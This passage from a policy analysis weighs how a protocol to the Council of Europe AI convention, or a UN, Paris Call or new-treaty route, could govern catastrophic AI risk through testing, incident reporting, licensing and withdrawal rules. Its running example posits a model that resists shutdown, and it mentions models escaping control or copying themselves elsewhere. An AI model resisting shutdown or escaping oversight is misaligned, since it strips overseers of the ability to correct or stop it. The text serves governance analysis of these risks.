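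Finke recommends a withdrawal period of four months for an agreement that limits the scale of AI training. He reasons that a country outside the agreement might suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up, and that members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months. This argument does not apply well to a protocol without the United States and China, because the leading developers would be outside it from the start.

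Scher and colleagues propose a year's notice of withdrawal to protect the countries that remain. During that year, the departing country would hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Few governments would agree to that, but the concern behind it is sound. Under Article 35, a government could give notice in January and let a company start a prohibited training run in May.

Three months' notice of withdrawal would be acceptable for a protocol that only requires assessments and warnings. A short notice period makes joining less risky, and if a party left, the others would mainly lose information. But a government might leave just when it had something to hide, so it should still have to report every incident that began before its withdrawal took effect. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule: a state that leaves remains responsible for what it did while it was bound.

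The protocol would need to require a year's notice and a statement of reasons from any country withdrawing from its binding limits. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also keeps a country bound if it is in an armed conflict when its notice runs out, and an AI protocol could do the same for a country dealing with a model that has escaped control. The drafters would also have to separate the protocol from Article 35 of the convention, which lets a government leave the convention in three months. If only parties to the convention could belong to the protocol, a government could use Article 35 to leave the convention and argue that it had left both.

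### A modest version (illustration)

This sketch is an illustration, not an existing proposal:

1. Each party registers developers and models above the threshold in the annex.
2. Developers must by law assess each model before training, internal use and release, and give the results to a national authority.
3. They report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk. The government warns the other parties within a day.
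4. Each party runs a 24-hour contact point, helps with urgent requests and takes part in a yearly exercise.
5. The protocol enters into force after five ratifications, including two from parties with testing institutes. A party can leave on three months' notice.

This version would have to override the research exemption and the option in Article 3(1)(b) to use voluntary measures. It could leave the exclusions for security and defence alone, but then no information would come from intelligence services or armed forces. The information duties would be the easiest to defend legally because they make Article 25 more precise. The existing conference could follow up on the reports, though it would have no power to inspect anyone.

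In the earlier case of a company whose internal model resists shutdown, the government might never find out under the convention alone. The modest protocol would have required the company to test for this before giving the model to staff, and the company might have caught it then. If the fault appeared later, the company would have at most three days to tell the authorities, and other governments could warn developers using similar methods. But the company could keep using the model after reporting the problem, unless national law allowed the authorities to stop it.

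### A strong version (illustration)

The second sketch keeps all the duties of the modest version and adds limits:

1. Developers need a licence to train a model above a higher threshold.
2. Nobody may use such a model, even internally, until a public institute has tested it with access to its inner workings.
3. Listed findings, such as resistance to shutdown, require an immediate halt. Work resumes only when the institute is satisfied with the repair.
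4. A party with credible evidence of a violation can request an inspection, and inspectors get access within 24 hours.
5. The parties review the limits after five years. The limits continue unless two thirds of the parties vote to relax them.
6. A party must give a year's notice and its reasons before it leaves.

The 24-hour rule comes from Scher and colleagues, who modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The five-year review comes from Finke, whose agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it for two more years. That default would favour any government that wanted the limits to end, since it could refuse to agree, and would give companies a date to prepare for. The sketch therefore reverses it.

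This version would face nearly every obstacle in the convention. The limits on training would need a new legal basis, because Article 16(4) covers only "uses" of AI. Governments would have to give up the security exemption or accept that intelligence services could run untested models. Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute would still exclude military models, and it would rule out the provision in Scher and colleagues' text that would allow military strikes, as a last resort, against a country developing superintelligence. The parties would also have to create and pay for a team of inspectors.

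The company in the example could not have given the model to its staff until the institute had tested it. If the tests missed the fault and staff discovered it later, the company would have to stop using the model, secure the copies and repair it under supervision. Another country could ask for an inspection if it suspected that the company was still using the model. However, the protocol would not cover the same fault in a California company's model unless the United States had joined.

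### Would the modest version be only symbolic?

Critics could fairly argue that the modest version would mostly require companies to produce documentation. EU law already requires much of it, and countries without frontier developers would have little to report. A government could ratify the protocol, receive a few notices a year and claim to be dealing with catastrophic risk.

That would be true if only such countries joined, but much less true if the UK joined, because British authorities would gain a legal right to information that developers now largely choose whether to share. A duty that specified the contents of a report could have saved the EU weeks after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in the summer of 2026. Reports would also help governments learn which faults are common, evidence they will need to write sensible limits.

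### Would anyone ratify the strong version?

States would probably not agree to such a protocol soon. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their own agreement does not exist. The countries that insisted on choosing their own measures for private companies would surely resist a far more intrusive rule requiring a licence to train a model, especially if rivals abroad faced no limits.

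Supporters can reply that politics may change quickly after a serious incident, and that governments will then use whatever text is ready. Scher and colleagues propose proceeding in stages, starting with transparency measures, and arms control has often developed this way. A protocol could contain both versions, with the limits in an optional second part that takes effect only once enough countries with large AI industries have accepted it. The European Social Charter of 1961 already lets governments choose among some of its obligations.

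This is the most practical design, because the warnings could start without waiting for agreement on the limits. Its weakness is that most governments would accept the warnings and put off the limits, so a company whose model resisted shutdown would have to report the fault but would not have to stop.

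## Would a separate treaty or another forum do better?

Other forums could attract more members than a protocol, but none is likely to produce binding rules soon. A new framework convention could cover more subjects and admit more countries, but governments would have to build it from nothing. The United Nations could include almost every country, though its Secretary-General has not made clear whether the framework he wants would be binding. A small group can act fastest, as the Paris Call of November 2026 showed, but that declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A protocol could still lead to a wider treaty if its drafters let countries outside the convention join.

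The times in this table are rough estimates based on earlier treaties.

| | Protocol to the convention | New framework convention | UN process | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely members | The EU and some of the UK, Japan, Canada and Norway | A core group, then any country | Up to 193 states | 10 to 20 states, perhaps with companies |
| Subject matter | Frontier AI, but not defence | Any AI issue, including military use | Safety and oversight of advanced models | Whatever the group agrees |
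| Legal force | Binds states that ratify | Binding, but vague until protocols follow | Undecided | None for a declaration |
| Time needed | 2½ to more than 9 years | Probably longer | A year for a political text, 5 or more for a treaty | Months for a declaration, years for a treaty |
| Staff and procedures | A secretariat and rules for adopting treaties | None yet | A secretariat, a yearly dialogue and a scientific panel | A network of testing institutes |

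### A new framework convention

Villalobos and Maas argue for a new framework convention on AI, separate from the Council of Europe's. They compare it with a "piecemeal" approach, in which governments write a separate treaty for each problem, with no system for adding to those treaties.

Their main concern about separate treaties is that rival groups of countries could adopt conflicting rules. The United States and its allies might agree on a treaty on model safety, while a second group, perhaps led by China, might write its own with stronger duties to share AI's benefits. A framework convention could keep both groups in one system by starting with general duties that both accept.

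A detailed treaty written in a hurry could also lock in poor rules for decades, because governments don't know what future AI systems will be able to do and treaties with many members are hard to amend. Governments could add protocols later, once they knew more.

Starting with a framework convention and adding protocols later can cause long delays. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention entered into force 10 and 21 years after it. The ozone treaties are an exception, as they took effect within months of each other. Some states also ratify a framework convention and then ignore its protocols. Villalobos and Maas doubt that it is safe to start with vague duties on AI, because some of the harms could come sooner than those of climate change or be harder to repair.

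They therefore propose a hybrid convention. It would contain detailed duties where governments already agree, and basic compliance checks that the parties could strengthen without a protocol. It would also list the protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to members' markets depend on meeting safety standards.

The hybrid would work only if governments agreed on something specific. Villalobos and Maas suggest bans on some highly advanced systems, such as those that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. That looks optimistic, since even the governments and companies that signed the Paris Call two years later set no common limits.

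Their evidence also weakens the case for using a framework convention for catastrophic risk in particular. They note that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to follow the piecemeal approach and have more specific duties and stronger checks. Catastrophic AI risk is a similarly narrow subject, so a single detailed treaty, such as the conditional one that Scholefield and colleagues propose, might suit it better. An easily amended annex could keep the treaty's thresholds up to date.

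Villalobos and Maas do not think the Council of Europe convention can serve as a global framework. It does too little to address advanced models, mostly repeats existing duties, has wide exclusions, and requires unanimous consent before most other countries can join. A protocol could fix much of this for frontier AI, but only if it had its own rule on who could join.

### The nine-protocol proposal

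*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, the 2024 proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, shows how much a new convention could cover. It suggests nine possible protocols:

- access to safe AI tools and skills
- the use of AI for global public goods, such as vaccines
- a fair division of the economic gains
- risks to public safety, including weapons and loss of control
- concentration of power over AI
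- highly persuasive AI and freedom of thought
- military uses of AI
- legitimate decisions about future AI that affects everyone
- worldwide discussion of human-level AI and AI that might be sentient

Governments would give the public safety protocol early priority because the harm could be extreme and might be only a few years away. They also share an interest in preventing it, which could make agreement easier. A core group could adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply to every country.

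Under the proposal, if scientists could not agree on how dangerous a type of model was, governments would base their decisions on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. The Council of Europe convention has no such rule, and a protocol could usefully borrow this one. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, since the uncertainty would count against them.

A new convention's wider range of subjects would help in negotiations. A country with no AI industry gains little directly from a promise to test models in California, but it might accept safety rules in return for access to AI tools. A Council of Europe protocol on catastrophic risk could offer that country little. A new convention could also deal with military AI, which the Council of Europe's Statute largely excludes from the organisation's work.

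However, the institutions would be hard to build. The safety protocol might need a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and enforce standards, a joint laboratory, and a body to settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose adapting existing bodies where possible, but no existing laboratory or agency has anything like these powers over AI. No governments seem to have started negotiating such a convention.

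### What is the United Nations offering?

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

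These are many of the subjects a protocol would cover. But a "framework" could be a treaty, a resolution or a set of guidelines, and Guterres did not specify which. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

The UN's great advantage is its membership. According to allAfrica, 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. No African country helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention. Countries that buy AI from abroad may also want different rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to be able to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and would make this a condition of sale. A group of mostly wealthy countries might not think to include such a rule.

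Guterres told the Security Council the next day that countries should use the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel to agree common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Using them would save time because both already exist. The panel warned in its preliminary report, published in July, that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). But neither body can make binding rules. The General Assembly also limited both to non-military AI when it created them in 2025, so they have much the same gap on defence as the Council of Europe.

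A year would be very fast for a UN treaty. The General Assembly ordered work on a cybercrime treaty in December 2019 and adopted the text five years later. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and Guterres, in the same speech to the Security Council, was still urging them to start negotiating a treaty. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from NYU CIC, a research centre at New York University, proposes that the Dialogue produce a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and five other results, and expects the work to take several years.

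A non-binding text by late 2027 is much more plausible. It could be useful if it settled what a safety test should include or which incidents governments should report, because a protocol could then make those definitions legally binding. But it would not meet the standard Guterres set in September, when he said that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

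### What did the Paris Call achieve?

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The list of signatories has grown since. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by that date. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, adding the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

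In substance, the Paris Call goes further than the Council of Europe convention in some respects. It lists loss of control as a risk. Developers promise to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, where the convention's research exemption is most problematic. The signatories also promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format, without sensitive details, and to give whistleblowers confidential channels.

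The wording is much weaker on enforcement. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The promise to shut models down covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not help with a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. On incident warnings, the signatories agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. The complaint is fair, because a company could sign and then set its own threshold for acceptable risk and its own timetable.

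The Paris Call still matters for a protocol because the two would have many of the same members. Of the nine countries on the Dutch list, Canada, Japan, Norway and the UK have signed the Council of Europe convention, and the EU has ratified it in place of Finland, France and the Netherlands. Only Bahrain and Sierra Leone would need an invitation. Canada, Japan and the UK had threatened to stay out of the convention if it applied to private companies, but in Paris they signed a commitment to strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Their position may have softened, although signing a declaration commits a country to much less than ratifying a treaty.

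These countries could instead write their own small treaty, which would avoid the convention's exclusions and the dispute over the EU's votes. This would save less time than it might seem, because ratification would still be slow and the EU might have to join in place of France and the Netherlands.

Another possible forum is the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The British government wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 cannot make binding law, but its members could agree to support rules written elsewhere.

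### Is a human rights treaty the right home?

Supporters of the convention can point to an existing text, a secretariat experienced in running treaties, and decades of judgments on the duty to protect life. GPPi (2026), a policy brief from the think tank that published Hoxtell's study, calls the convention an imperfect but solid foundation for aligning AI with human rights and democratic values. The brief is about the convention as a whole, so it supports a protocol on catastrophic risk only indirectly.

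Another argument for a human rights treaty, which no published source seems to make, is that measures against catastrophic risk could themselves threaten rights. To find an escaped model, for example, a government might demand to know what every customer of a cloud company was running. A protocol to the convention could require such searches to be necessary, proportionate and open to challenge in court, while a treaty written only by security officials might leave out these safeguards.

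Nobody seems to have published a case against a catastrophic-risk protocol specifically, but human rights groups could argue that it would distract from people whom AI is already harming, such as asylum seekers wrongly rejected by faulty software. This objection would be strong unless governments provided extra money, because the Council of Europe's AI staff are already busy.

Opponents could also warn that a protocol would slow ratification of the convention. Ministers might wait to see the new text, or companies might tell parliaments that the convention was the first step towards strict controls. That fear could delay votes even though the protocol would be optional. A sensible precaution would be to start drafting now but open the protocol for signature only once the convention is in force. Drafting would probably take at least several months anyway, so waiting might add little delay.

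A more serious danger is that larger states could join a modest protocol and claim to have dealt with the problem. Villalobos and Maas warn that framework conventions can create "the illusion of comprehensive international regulation" and crowd out better solutions. A protocol on testing and warnings could have this effect if governments cited it whenever someone proposed limits on dangerous models. The drafters could respond by adding a duty to negotiate further rules by a fixed date, but such a duty is easy to evade. Since 1970, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has required its parties to pursue disarmament talks in good faith, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

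### Could a protocol be the first step to a wider treaty?

The best precedent is the tax convention that the Council of Europe and the OECD opened only to their own members in 1988. After the G20 called for more tax cooperation at its 2009 London summit, governments amended the convention to admit other countries. More than 140 countries and territories, including China, now take part.

An AI protocol could follow the same path, with a small group testing the rules before others joined. But G20 leaders had also threatened sanctions against tax havens, which gave reluctant governments a strong reason to cooperate. Market access might provide similar pressure for AI. According to allAfrica, Macron argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling their models. That would work only if enough large markets imposed the condition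 together.

The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 took many of its provisions from the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, including those on 24-hour contact points and preserving data. A protocol's rules on testing and incident warnings could spread to a global treaty in the same way, even if most countries never joined the protocol.

According to Villalobos and Maas, Brazil stayed out of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention until 2022 and India had still not joined when they wrote, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. Russia, which also stayed out, led the push for the UN alternative. A protocol that European governments wrote with a few allies could provoke the rival treaty that Villalobos and Maas fear. The Committee of Ministers could reduce that risk by inviting countries such as India, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore to help draft the text and letting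 them join without first becoming parties to the convention.

The drafters would also have to plan for a later, wider treaty that is weaker than the protocol. A later treaty generally prevails over an earlier one, so a global agreement with lenient testing rules could override the protocol's stricter ones unless it expressly let countries keep them.
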